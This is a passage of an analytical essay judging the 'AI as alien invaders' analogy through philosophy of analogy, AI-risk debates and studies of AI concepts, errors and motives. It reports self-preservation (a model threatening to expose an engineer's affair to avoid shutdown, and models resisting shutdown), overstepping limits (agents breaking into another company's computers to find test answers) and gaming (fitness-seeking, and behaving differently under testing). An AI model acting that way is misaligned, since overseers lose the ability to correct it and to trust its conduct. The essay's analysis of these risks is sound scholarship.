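Reid's rows match well, but his argument is weak because turning on an axis and having a moon do little to explain why Earth has life. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* describes how the philosopher Paul Bartha built a theory around this problem. He thought the usual advice on analogies relies too much on matching rows, and he concentrated on the connections within the source. In a good analogy, the shared features help produce the further feature in the source, and no known difference would stop them from doing so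 in the target.

A discovery from 1934 passes this test. The pharmacologist Schaumann was testing meperidine, a compound with a chemical structure similar to morphine's. It made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed he was right. Morphine's structure explains both of its effects, so a similar compound that produced one was a good candidate for producing the other.

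*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) discusses the philosopher John Norton's view that each good analogy depends on a particular fact about the two cases, and that no general scheme can replace that fact. Whether or not a general test is possible, anyone who compares AI to aliens has to say what connects the shared features to the conclusion.

Analogies with aliens are unusually weak because nobody has observed an alien civilisation, whereas Schaumann knew a lot about morphine and Reid knew that Earth had life. The comparison therefore can't provide facts about how superior beings behave, only a judgement about how people should behave if an alien ship were coming.

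Courts reason from judgements of this kind. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The customer had no chance to examine the drink beforehand. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane because, although his case was similar in most ways, he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

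An analogy can make a claim "plausible" in the strong sense that it has a certain probability, or in the weaker sense that it deserves investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Darwin compared natural selection to the breeding of farm animals, and said this made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree". That was enough to justify checking it against the facts. A judgement about what to do if an alien ship were coming can likewise show that AI deserves investigation, but not how probable a disaster is, because it doesn't include any record of how often such ships do harm.

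### Do the shared features lead to the conclusions?

Aliens and superintelligence are alike in a few important ways. Both would be more capable than people and might think in ways people find hard to predict. No one knows whether either would be conscious. There are more known differences than similarities, and some of the differences make AI the harder case.

| | Alien visitors | Superintelligence | Effect of the difference |
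|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | They decide to come | People decide to build it | People can stop or change it |
| Arrival | Sudden | Probably by degrees, after weaker systems | People can learn from the weaker systems, unless the last steps are very fast |
| Supplies | They bring their own | It needs human power stations, chip factories and data centres | People have some leverage, which shrinks as they come to depend on AI |
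| Culture | No shared language or history | It learns from human writing | Communication is easier, and so is manipulation |
| Inner workings | Probably closed to us | Developers can read and edit the numbers that make up the system | This helps as far as developers understand the numbers |
| Contact | Probably through a few officials | With hundreds of millions of people at once | Containment is harder |

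How human-like this training makes AI systems is a question for experiments on the systems themselves.

The 2014 argument for preparation holds up well despite these differences. Preparing for the aliens makes sense because they would be more capable than people, could do great good or great harm, and might leave no time to prepare once they had arrived. Superintelligence is by definition more capable than people, and the other two features are at least credible. Preparation could also achieve more for AI than for aliens, because researchers can experiment on today's models and change the next ones, whereas people would have little to study before the aliens came except a message. But AI's gradual arrival weakens the case for doing all the work now, because some of it can wait until people know more.

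The article's description of how little people were doing is out of date, because AI companies and the British government now employ safety teams. Hinton still says, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), that people could do many things to prevent a disaster but are not putting in nearly enough effort. He may be right, but we can't learn how much preparation is enough from a story in which humanity makes none.

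Hinton's comparison with an alien invasion fleet holds up less well. An invasion fleet is hostile by definition, but whether a superintelligence would be hostile is one of the main points in dispute, so the analogy can't be used to show that it would be. A fleet with unknown intentions would be a fairer comparison, and it would still give reason for concern, though a weaker one.

Hinton does have an argument for hostility, based on instrumental convergence, and the comparison with an alien fleet makes it neither stronger nor weaker. In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he cited a case in which an AI system found emails suggesting that an engineer who might turn it off was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. The fleet is also a poor illustration of the argument, because invaders would not get their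 goals from us. Ma quotes Hinton as saying that the main concern of today's systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

In Harari's version, the premise better supports the conclusion. If visitors made better plans, weapons and laws than people do, power could pass to them whatever their motives. But visitors would presumably bring the supplies they needed, whereas AI runs in data centres whose electricity people can cut off. Hinton doubts that this would help for long. He told Zhao that a much smarter AI would talk the person in charge of the switch out of using it, for instance by warning that the power would fail and people would starve. That warning would be true only if people had already let AI run the power supply and kept no other way of running it. So Harari's conclusion depends partly on choices that people have yet to make.

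Alexander's starship analogy holds up best because he uses it to support only a narrow claim. Cowen seemed to be reasoning that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will probably be fine. The starship is a counterexample, since nobody can predict the outcome but calm would be foolish. It doesn't need to resemble AI in any other way. However, refuting an argument for safety doesn't show that there is danger, and Alexander presents his 33% estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction as a separate judgement.

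Cowen could fairly answer that the starship analogy leaves out what people would give up. People lose little by worrying about the ship, but they would have lost a great deal by refusing to use fire until they understood its effects. This is a serious objection to using the analogy to argue for stopping AI research, but it doesn't justify concluding that AI is safe because its effects are unpredictable.

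Russell's servants raise the problem of control most directly. Like AI, they take orders from a weaker party. Hinton says he knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby controlling its mother. He wants developers to build AI that cares about people more than about itself. Nobody could shape an alien species this way, because it would arrive with its aims already formed.

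The difference is real, but how much it helps is uncertain. Evolution took a very long time to produce maternal instincts, and Hinton gives researchers a goal without a method for reaching it. He had held the idea for only a few months when he gave the interview. He also concedes that some AI "mothers" might go rogue and that only other AI mothers could restrain them. Russell's analogy identifies a real problem, but we can't use it to judge whether the problem is solvable, because the most promising solution, giving AI maternal instincts, would not be possible with aliens.

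### Barnett's critique and the replies

Barnett would prefer people to drop most of these comparisons. His examples include octopuses, an engineered virus, the sorcerer's apprentice and Russell's aliens. He thinks people usually choose an analogy for the image it evokes. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, once relayed a comparison between training AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the comparison uses a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which he considers equally valid.

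The chimpanzee example shows that a carefully raised animal can turn on its owner, but it isn't evidence that AI probably will. Barnett accepts the analogy only as a way to explain the possibility. He also complains that a vivid analogy can make a speaker seem to have a model of how AI works when they don't. A listener who hears "alien" may imagine a creature that shares no history with humans and wants to exterminate them, even if the speaker meant only that AI is hard to predict.

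He then gives his own picture, which he says is not an argument. He expected AI to develop within human society, learn from human data and do jobs designed for people. Companies would select systems that customers trusted, progress would be incremental, and regulation would increase. Nearly three years later, hundreds of millions of people do use AI, and companies do shape its behaviour. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, so developing within human society has not made AI systems reliably safe.

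David Manheim, replying under the post, objected that Barnett had no better method. The systems in dispute don't exist yet, so nobody can describe them directly. Barnett had called his picture a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", and Manheim answered that this also rests on an intuition that a steady path is simpler or more likely than a sudden jump. He called the extrapolation "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". An explicit analogy at least lets other people see the argument.

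Manheim is right about systems far in the future, but researchers can study present ones without an analogy, by measuring how often a model leaves its test environment. We learn something about AI from their results, though little about superintelligence, and tests of the next model can prove those results wrong.

Chris Leong made the more practical argument that most people need something concrete to think with, and that it would be a losing strategy if only those worried about AI gave up analogies. He proposed pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI falls between the two. He also defended the chimpanzee analogy, arguing that many people assume AI will turn out well if its developers treat it like a child, and that the chimpanzee is a reminder that good behaviour early on can be deceptive. Barnett agreed that such deception is possible but saw no strong reason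 to expect it.

Leong's proposal would improve most uses of the alien analogy. Someone who compares AI to an invasion fleet could also compare it to a new colleague trained on everything the firm has ever written, and say which features of AI fit each comparison. This is harder than it sounds, because the speaker also chooses the second comparison and can choose a weak one.

Another reply is that people should judge an analogy by the point it is used to make, not by overall resemblance. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaken strings, and it would be silly to object that fields are not made of string. This reply fits Bartha's theory and explains why the starship analogy works even though a starship is very unlike a computer program. It doesn't justify the invasion fleet analogy, because the fleet's hostility bears directly on Hinton's point.

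Barnett allows a stronger use of analogy, in which the analogy serves as one case in a reference class. He says that anyone who argues this way should look for all the relevant cases, including inconvenient ones, and count how often the outcome occurs. Alien contact can't contribute to such a count because there are no known cases.

### Which estimates can the analogy improve?

Spending decisions depend on estimates of the arrival date, the probability of hostility, the size of the harm and how tractable the problem is. The analogy might help with any of these estimates.

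For the arrival date, the analogy adds nothing. Each speaker puts in a date that he already believes.

| Speaker and year | When the aliens arrive | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hawking and colleagues, 2014 | In a few decades | Around mid-century |
| Russell, 2019 | In 30 to 50 years | 2049 to 2069 |
| Harari, 2023 | In five years | 2028 |
| Hinton, 2023 | They have already landed | 2023 or earlier |
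| Hinton's fleet | In about ten years | Mid-2030s |

A telescope also suggests a clear view of something distant, which Hinton says nobody has. He told Zhao that predicting AI is like driving in fog. If 100 yards of fog let through only 1% of the light from the car ahead, 200 yards let through 1% of that 1%, or 0.01%. A driver can see the tail lights well at one distance and not at all at twice that distance. Hinton thinks people can see a year or two ahead in AI, but that ten years is "much too far". Both images may support the same policy, since fog is a reason to slow down, but they can't both be right about how well people can predict when superintelligence will arrive.

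The analogy makes arrival practically certain, because someone has seen the fleet or received a message from aliens on their way, whereas the arrival of superintelligence is disputed. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if superintelligence arrives. Someone who pictures the fleet will put the total risk at 10%. But LEAP's experts in effect gave AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and superintelligence can hardly come sooner than AGI, so on their figures the risk from superintelligence arriving by 2050 is at most about 4%. A fairer analogy is an object that astronomers think has a 40% chance of being an alien ship. People would still prepare, but they would also fund better telescopes to find out what it was.

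The probability of hostility is no easier to estimate, because ignorance alone doesn't produce a usable number. Alexander says the aliens on his starship may be scientists or missionaries, may want to buy uranium, or may be long dead. He rightly warns against dividing 100% by the number of explanations, because anyone could make the danger look smaller by inventing more of them. But he also suggests giving a statement a 50% probability if you are totally uncertain about it. Applying that to "the aliens will kill us", "they only want to study us" and "they only want to convert us" gives a total of 150%, although at most one can be true.

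Past cases don't produce one either, because people disagree about which cases count. Alexander gives two rival reference classes. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have failed to kill humanity. On the other side, he says, a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, and wiped it out each time. A standard formula for small samples, Laplace's rule, estimates the chance of an outcome that has happened *s* times in *n* cases as

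(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The inventions give 1/102, or about 1%, and the species give 13/14, or about 93%. The species record is also less clear than it sounds, since fossils suggest that *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* both lived in East Africa for perhaps half a million years at the same time. Alexander concludes that base rates can't replace arguments about AI itself.

Hinton has kept talking about alien beings while giving estimates of the risk from 1% to 20%, so the image is only loosely connected to the probability. In a 2025 session, he more or less accepted a figure of 20% within 20 years for catastrophe, and said that such numbers are "all just gut feelings" (Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025)). In the podcast interview about the fleet, he gave his usual 10% to 20%, explained that this meant nobody had a clue, and said that the chance was definitely more than 1%.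 Then, this October, the headline of Alpañés's *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026) quoted him as giving a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". These figures may cover different periods or outcomes.

The analogy is slightly more useful for thinking about the size of the harm. It illustrates how a more capable group could do permanent damage without hating anyone, for example by taking over land or energy that others need. Constantin quotes Hinton's warning that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance", which would be just as true of a successful invasion. But the analogy shows only how bad the worst case could be. Alexander points out that aliens might settle on Venus and ignore the Earth. A failed AI takeover might likewise do only limited damage. Because AI is arriving gradually, smaller failures are also more likely to come before an irreversible one.

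The fleet analogy misleads about tractability in two opposite ways. It makes the technical problem look too hard, because people could build defences against invaders but could not retrain them. Developers can retrain a model, and Anthropic's success in reducing sandbox-breaking shows that this sometimes works, at least in tests. The analogy also makes the political problem look too easy, because no company would make money from an invasion and no government would want the fleet to reach its country first, whereas superintelligence has investors and rival governments that each hope to get it before the others. Hinton told Zhao that he expects countries to cooperate on preventing AI from taking over, since none of them wants that, but not on making AI smarter.

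People waiting for an alien fleet also can't decide whether it comes, though they can fight, hide or negotiate. The people who build AI could decide not to build superintelligence, or to build it later, an option that someone who thinks only of invaders may overlook. As an invented example, suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and companies will certainly build it unless a treaty stops them. A treaty with a one-in-five chance of working would lower the risk from 10% to 8% without any advance in safety research. If it worked, it would also prevent whatever good a safe superintelligence could have done, so the lower risk doesn't prove that the treaty is worth having.

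The comparison with an alien fleet fits some actors better than others. Neither a small country without an AI industry nor a single company whose rivals keep developing AI can do much to stop superintelligence from arriving, but the United States and China together could do a great deal.

Some of the other comparisons make it clearer that people can choose whether to build AI. Russell's servants come only because people invite them. At the 2025 session Hinton compared AI to a cute tiger cub, which grows up gradually and which its owner could give away, though Barnett would presumably ask why AI should be compared to a tiger rather than a puppy. The remark about "creating alien beings" also makes people responsible for the aliens, but having "a couple of years to adapt" suggests that their arrival is already settled. Hinton doesn't believe it is inevitable. According to Kennedy, he wants to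 slow AI development, whereas nobody could slow an alien fleet.

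## How alien are today's AI systems?

Hinton calls AI systems "alien beings". Because these systems already exist, people can check whether the description fits. A system could be alien in at least four ways. It might sort the world into concepts that people don't have, make mistakes that people wouldn't make, pursue things that no person would want, or talk like a person but work quite differently inside. It could be alien in one way and not the others, and only alien motives would make it much like a hostile alien fleet.

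### Concepts

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems' use of our words isn't enough to show that they share our concepts. Suppose a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk". The bank takes this to mean that Lucie may not repay a loan. But the system may be sorting people by a different pattern that only partly overlaps with failing to repay, and it would still print the same words.

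Metasemantics is the study of what gives words their meaning. The sources could include speakers' intentions, a community's conventions, or a chain of uses that leads from Aristotle to people who say "Aristotle" today. An AI system may have no intentions and take no part in conventions, so something else may fix what its words mean. Cappelen and Dever suggest, as one possibility, that what GPT-3, a language model from 2020, meant by "snow is white" depends partly on how a web archive extracted and stored its text. They would reject the claim that a pet rock is saying it's snowing because of where its quartz crystals lie, since the crystals' positions can't explain why the statement would be true in some conditions and false in others.

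Cappelen and Dever's clearest example of an alien concept is a system that searches medical, weather and crime records to find out why people in one community are dying younger. The cause it finds might not fit "disease", "violence" or any other human category. People could still look for the nearest concept of their own, or name the new category and try to learn it from examples. The problem matters for safety because a rule against injuring people works only if the system has something close enough to our concept of injury. Cappelen and Dever nevertheless call AI systems "fundamentally different, but not alien", partly because people build them to draw distinctions that people care about, such as the one between malignant and benign tumours.

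Their argument shows only that alien concepts are possible. To find out whether AI systems have them, researchers give people and models the same task and compare the results. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes one such study, in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million judgements about which object in a group was the odd one out. From these they worked out 66 dimensions along which people and two older AI models seemed to compare 1,854 objects. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related", and aligned strongly with people's.

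Language models group words somewhat as people do, but they agree less with people about which members of a category are typical. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 models on data from classic psychology experiments, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. When they grouped the models' internal representations of the words, the groups resembled human categories, with a typical best score of about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. But most models' correlation with people was below 0.2 on typicality, such as how much more typical a fruit an orange is than a squash. The method needs access to a model's internal numbers, so the study left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

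Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including some of those closed models, in *The Grounding Gap*. They asked each model to list whatever came to mind for abstract nouns, then compared the kinds of answer it gave with the kinds people had given in earlier studies. A person asked about "art" might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, whereas the correlation between two groups of people would be above 0.9. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

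The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate words directly on qualities such as colour and emotion. The best model's correlation with people's ratings came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people. The models can evidently recover much of what people associate with a word when asked, even though they don't produce it unprompted.

Brain recordings point to a similar gap. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded the brain activity of a speaker telling eight stories and of 22 people listening to them. Twenty other people and five models rated the words on ten dimensions, including space, causality and emotion. Both sets of ratings helped explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's. Larger models came closer to the human pattern, but differences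 remained and were greatest for emotion, social content and whether something is alive. The newest of the five models was GPT-4.1, from 2025, so current models may do better.

The concepts are therefore mostly familiar, and the largest known gaps involve feelings and social life. These gaps matter because a rule about harm depends on both. But a model that seldom mentions grief unprompted may still identify actions that would cause it.

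### Errors

The evidence for alien errors is stronger. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question without a calculator or other tools.

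The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. A stricter score measures the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four variants four times. The same five models averaged 86% on that score.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
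| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

A fall of this kind is unsurprising in itself. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on each try and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, less often than the best models on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't give people repeated tries, so nobody knows whether a person would beat 86%.

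The pattern of the models' errors looks alien. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the kinds that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models. An AI judge attributed 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception, and a second AI judge put the share at 72%. Extra reasoning did little to improve performance on visual tasks. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter measure from 55% to 97.5% in mathematical tasks but only from 67% to 70% in visual ones.

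Models can also perform very differently on nearly identical questions. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three variants together produced 11 failures.

In 8% of its wrong answers, the model made more familiar errors. It either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Three of four people made a similar mistake when a question mentioned an event that never happened, and they answered with the name of a real treaty.

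The exam probably makes models look worse than they are in everyday use, because a question was included only if at least one of a small set of earlier models got it wrong. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so newer models still have these weaknesses. This makes it hard to judge what a system can safely do. *Reasons not to trust AI* points out that passing the bar exam is better evidence of legal competence in a person than in an AI, because we know which other abilities people who pass it usually have. Similarly, someone who has watched a model prove a theorem would naturally expect it to be able to count mugs, and could be wrong.

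### Motives

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the best-known case for alien motives in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train a system for one thing and get another. They expect a mature AI's preferences to be complicated, practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. They argue that a superintelligence with such preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

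Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their argument on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, yet it produced peacocks with enormous tails and people who love ice cream. Someone who knew only what selection favoured could hardly have predicted either. AI training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a network to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to produce equally surprising results.

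Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that natural selection and gradient descent differ in an important way. Selection acts only on the genome, which contains little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly, which they consider much closer to how a brain learns. For example, a child raised where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably learn to think so too.

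Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that evolution could not have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. A model, by contrast, learns what "honesty" means from human writing early in its training. It could know the concept without being motivated by it, but developers can at least try to make it care about something it already understands.

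These are good reasons not to rely on evolution as a guide, but the comparison with upbringing is too comforting. In a point-by-point response titled *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. objects that children don't reliably absorb their society's rules about extramarital sex.

Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that the book offers no evidence. Its online supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, does list cases in which AI systems "steer in alien directions", including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people in tests, Grok praising Hitler, ChatGPT flattering its users, and chatbots driving people to delusion. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is recognisably human, since Hitler was a person. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone.

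Yudkowsky and Soares give friendly behaviour little weight because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. They argue that, by this reasoning, any good behaviour could be part of a plot, so nothing could count against the theory.

The best answer to them is that we trust the colleague with the cookies because we have long experience of people who bring food to work, and almost none of them are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of systems more capable than people. S.K. also points out that no present model could take over or survive without human help, so even one with hostile aims would gain nothing by trying. Both theories predict that weak systems will mostly behave well, so we can't use their good behavior to decide which theory is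 right.

But this answer also weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If present behaviour is such weak evidence of a superintelligence's motives, it can't support the claim that good motives are vanishingly unlikely. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes a sensible middle position, that an argument can be unfalsifiable and still be right. It adds that people's estimates then depend heavily on how far they trust theory over experience.

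Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems are like Microsoft, hard to switch off but unable to conquer the world. During that period, developers could find and correct faults, which would also test the theory if the faults were visible. Their visibility is less certain now that models often suspect when someone is testing them.

Both sides have a stake in this debate. Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work, while Yudkowsky and Soares earn their living at an institute that warns about AI.

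Direct evidence on what models prefer is still limited, but it supports a weaker version of the book's claim. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. More capable models chose more consistently, as if they ranked the outcomes on a single scale, and GPT-4o's choices put different values on lives in different countries. No developer is likely to have wanted that. But because the models had to pick one option each time, a weak preference could look like a strong one.

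Other evidence comes from how models misbehave. Carlsmith, writing in November 2025 shortly before he joined Anthropic, found that when models deceived people or resisted shutdown, it was mostly for reasons a person could recognise. They were trying to finish a task, be helpful or prevent harm, or were playing a different character, though a few may have sought power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a really strange goal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 fit this pattern, because they were looking for the answers to a test.

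*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* reports signs of "fitness-seeking", in which a model aims at whatever would earn it a high score or get its behaviour reinforced. Developers did not intend this motive, but it is a familiar one, since a student who cares only about grades has a similar fault. The best candidates for alien motives are odder and less clearly dangerous, and they do not amount to plans. S.K. cites GPT-4o's obsession with spirals and the "spiritual bliss" of some Claude models, which tended to drift into mystical language when two copies talked at length. So far, researchers have documented unintended motives well, but not alien ones.

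### What lies beneath the human manner?

Some people picture a chatbot as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, behind a friendly mask. Fluent conversation is poor evidence against this picture, because people attribute minds to almost anything. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles move on a screen described a chase and an escape. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the same habit with text, after the tendency to see faces in clouds. But this habit should make us equally suspicious of the shoggoth picture, since imagining a monster with secret plans also attributes a mind to the chatbot.

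Similar answers can come from different internal processes. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) asked people and four models to rate 240 sentences for qualities such as sarcasm and emotion. The ratings agreed closely, but the patterns of similarity among the sentences did not, especially for idioms and Gen Z slang, and making a model larger hardly helped. Three of the four models were fairly small, so this is modest evidence about the best current systems.

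Carlsmith warns against reading too much into such differences. Human behaviour also comes from complicated mechanisms that nobody fully understands, and safety depends on what the whole system does. All AI systems have strange internal mechanisms, including those that have never done any harm.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject the idea that there is any mind behind a chatbot's persona. In a 2025 article in *Science*, "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", they argue that it is a mistake to think of large models as intelligent agents. They compare them instead to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that many others have gathered. On this view, a chatbot is more like a library that can rearrange its books into an answer, and it has no wants of its own.

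This view explains why models built from human writing should have mostly human concepts, and why any misbehavior should take forms that people have already described. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models from rival companies resembled one another far more than they resembled people. This view would also explain that finding, which the researchers think may partly reflect overlapping training data.

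The view fits agents less well. Developers now also train models by rewarding success at long tasks, and a system that spends days working around barriers is doing something no library does. Even if an AI system has no mind of its own, it isn't necessarily safe. A bureaucracy has no mind either, but it can carry out a policy that most of its staff would never have chosen.

### Why likeness to people is no proof of safety

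Today's AI systems are less alien than Hinton's phrase suggests. Their concepts are largely familiar, and their motives are often unintended but seldom strange. Their errors follow an unfamiliar pattern, though, and nobody can yet measure well how much their inner workings differ from ours. Barnett and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from similar evidence, and argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to people.

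People lie, blackmail and seize power, though, and some have organised genocides. S.K. replies that if AI systems had human drives, keeping them safe might be no easier than it would have been to stop Germans from embracing Nazism. Dictators also need soldiers and officials to obey them, and they eventually die. A superintelligence might not depend on people or die, so the same fault could do much more damage in a machine than in a person.

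But alien motives need not be dangerous. Image-recognition programs make mistakes that no person would, and many are still reliable enough to use. Carlsmith thinks the aim should be systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he doesn't think they have to refuse for human-like reasons. He admits that strange motives would make it harder to predict whether a system would still refuse in a new situation, and he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in AI smarter than people.

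People also keep one another in check partly because they differ, so one official may refuse an order that another would carry out. Thousands of copies of one model would share its faults, and different models may share more faults than their makers expect, as did the 15 that failed the same spatial question. That shared failure in reading pictures is a reason to test whether one AI system would catch another's misconduct before relying on it to do so, though it doesn't show that the models have common motives.

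## What can be learned from studies of contact with extraterrestrials?

Researchers have written about contact with aliens for more than fifty years, mostly as part of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Although they have never observed an alien, their work may help people think systematically about AI or offer lessons for policy.

### The ways contact could go

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) tried to cover the whole range of outcomes of contact, while many writers describe only one that suits their hopes or fears. Their paper, *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, counts any effect on humanity as contact, even the discovery of a signal from a civilisation that never hears of us. They also thought any aliens we met would almost certainly have better technology than ours. We have had radio for only about a century, so another civilisation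 is unlikely to be at the same early stage, and one that could reach us would be ahead of us. The outcome would then depend mainly on what the aliens wanted.

In the beneficial scenarios, merely detecting aliens would show that we are not alone. Cooperative aliens might also discuss mathematics with us, help to cure diseases or explain how to avoid a technological catastrophe. Even a failed attack could be useful if people copied the invaders' machines. Baum and colleagues give two reasons to expect cooperation: aggressive civilisations may destroy themselves, and fast-growing ones may run out of resources, so those that last may tend to be peaceful.

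In the neutral scenarios, we might never notice the aliens, who could be hiding, too far away or too strange to recognise. Or we might find them and gain little. For example, we might decode their broadcasts and discover only old television programmes, or have to look after stranded aliens who could offer nothing in return.

The harmful scenarios are the most numerous. Selfish aliens, who care only about their own civilisation, might take Earth's resources, enslave people or get rid of a possible rival. Aliens that Baum and colleagues call universalist, who value something such as life equally wherever it occurs, could also harm us on principle. They might replace us if they could support more lives with Earth's resources than we do, or attack early if they saw humanity expanding quickly and feared for other civilisations.

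Aliens could also harm people by accident. They could bring a disease, crush people while doing something else, or lose control of their own AI. A message alone could do harm if it contained a computer virus or instructions for a device that turned out to be dangerous. Even friendly contact might demoralise people so badly that their societies collapsed.

Several of these mechanisms have rough counterparts in AI.

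| Mechanism in the 2011 study | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Selfish aliens get rid of a rival | A system seeks power to protect its own goal |
| Universalist aliens could support more lives without us | A system pursues a well-meant goal in a way that harms people |
| Aliens crush people while doing something else | Agents break into another company's computers to finish a test |
| A message leads people to build a dangerous device | A chatbot gives a novice dangerous instructions |
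| Contact demoralises a society | People lose skills that they leave to machines |

The evidence for the entries on the right comes entirely from AI. The 2011 study is useful as a checklist. Its most useful item is probably the universalist aliens, which show that a system with generous values could still be dangerous if those values gave no special weight to the people already here.

Baum and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios, because they have no observations of aliens to base estimates on. They warn that the large number of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely. Physics can limit a few quantities, such as how fast a civilisation could spread, but they leave a full risk calculation to later work. They argue that the exercise is useful training, because someone who has thought through many scenarios may recognise a real one sooner. That is plausible, but they don't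 test it. People who use such a list for AI can at least check which items appear in incident reports.

### From Columbus to aliens to machines

The best-known warning about real aliens came from Hawking in 2010. Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel, quotes his description of nomads in massive ships who have used up their home planet and are looking for other planets to conquer. He called trying to contact aliens "a little too risky" and thought a visit would turn out much as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans.

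In 2014 Hawking also warned that full AI could end the human race. The astrophysicist Mario Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, remarked that the two warnings together could imply we should neither look for advanced aliens nor try to build superior machines. Speakers who compare AI to an invading fleet often argue first from European conquest to hostile aliens, and then from hostile aliens to hostile machines.

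Only the first step, from human conquest to aliens, starts from something that happened. The second, from aliens to AI, adds no observations, because whatever we think we know about alien invaders came from human history. Someone who considers Columbus a good guide to AI could argue that directly. Going through aliens can only add another place for the argument to fail. If, to use invented figures, there is a 50% chance that conquest is a good guide to aliens and an independent 50% chance that aliens are a good guide to AI, the chance that both steps are sound is only 25%.

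Worries about AI have also shaped ideas about aliens. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes how SETI researchers projected their worries about Earth onto the aliens they imagined. In 1965 the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky listed the creation of artificial intelligent beings among the crises that might destroy a civilisation. At a US–Soviet conference in 1971, an American astronomer proposed exploding both countries' nuclear arsenals far from Earth as a signal to other worlds. Baum and colleagues' list includes an alien AI that escapes its makers, an idea they took from writing about AI. Some of the fears about aliens that people now use to describe AI therefore began as fears about AI.

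### What decided the conquests

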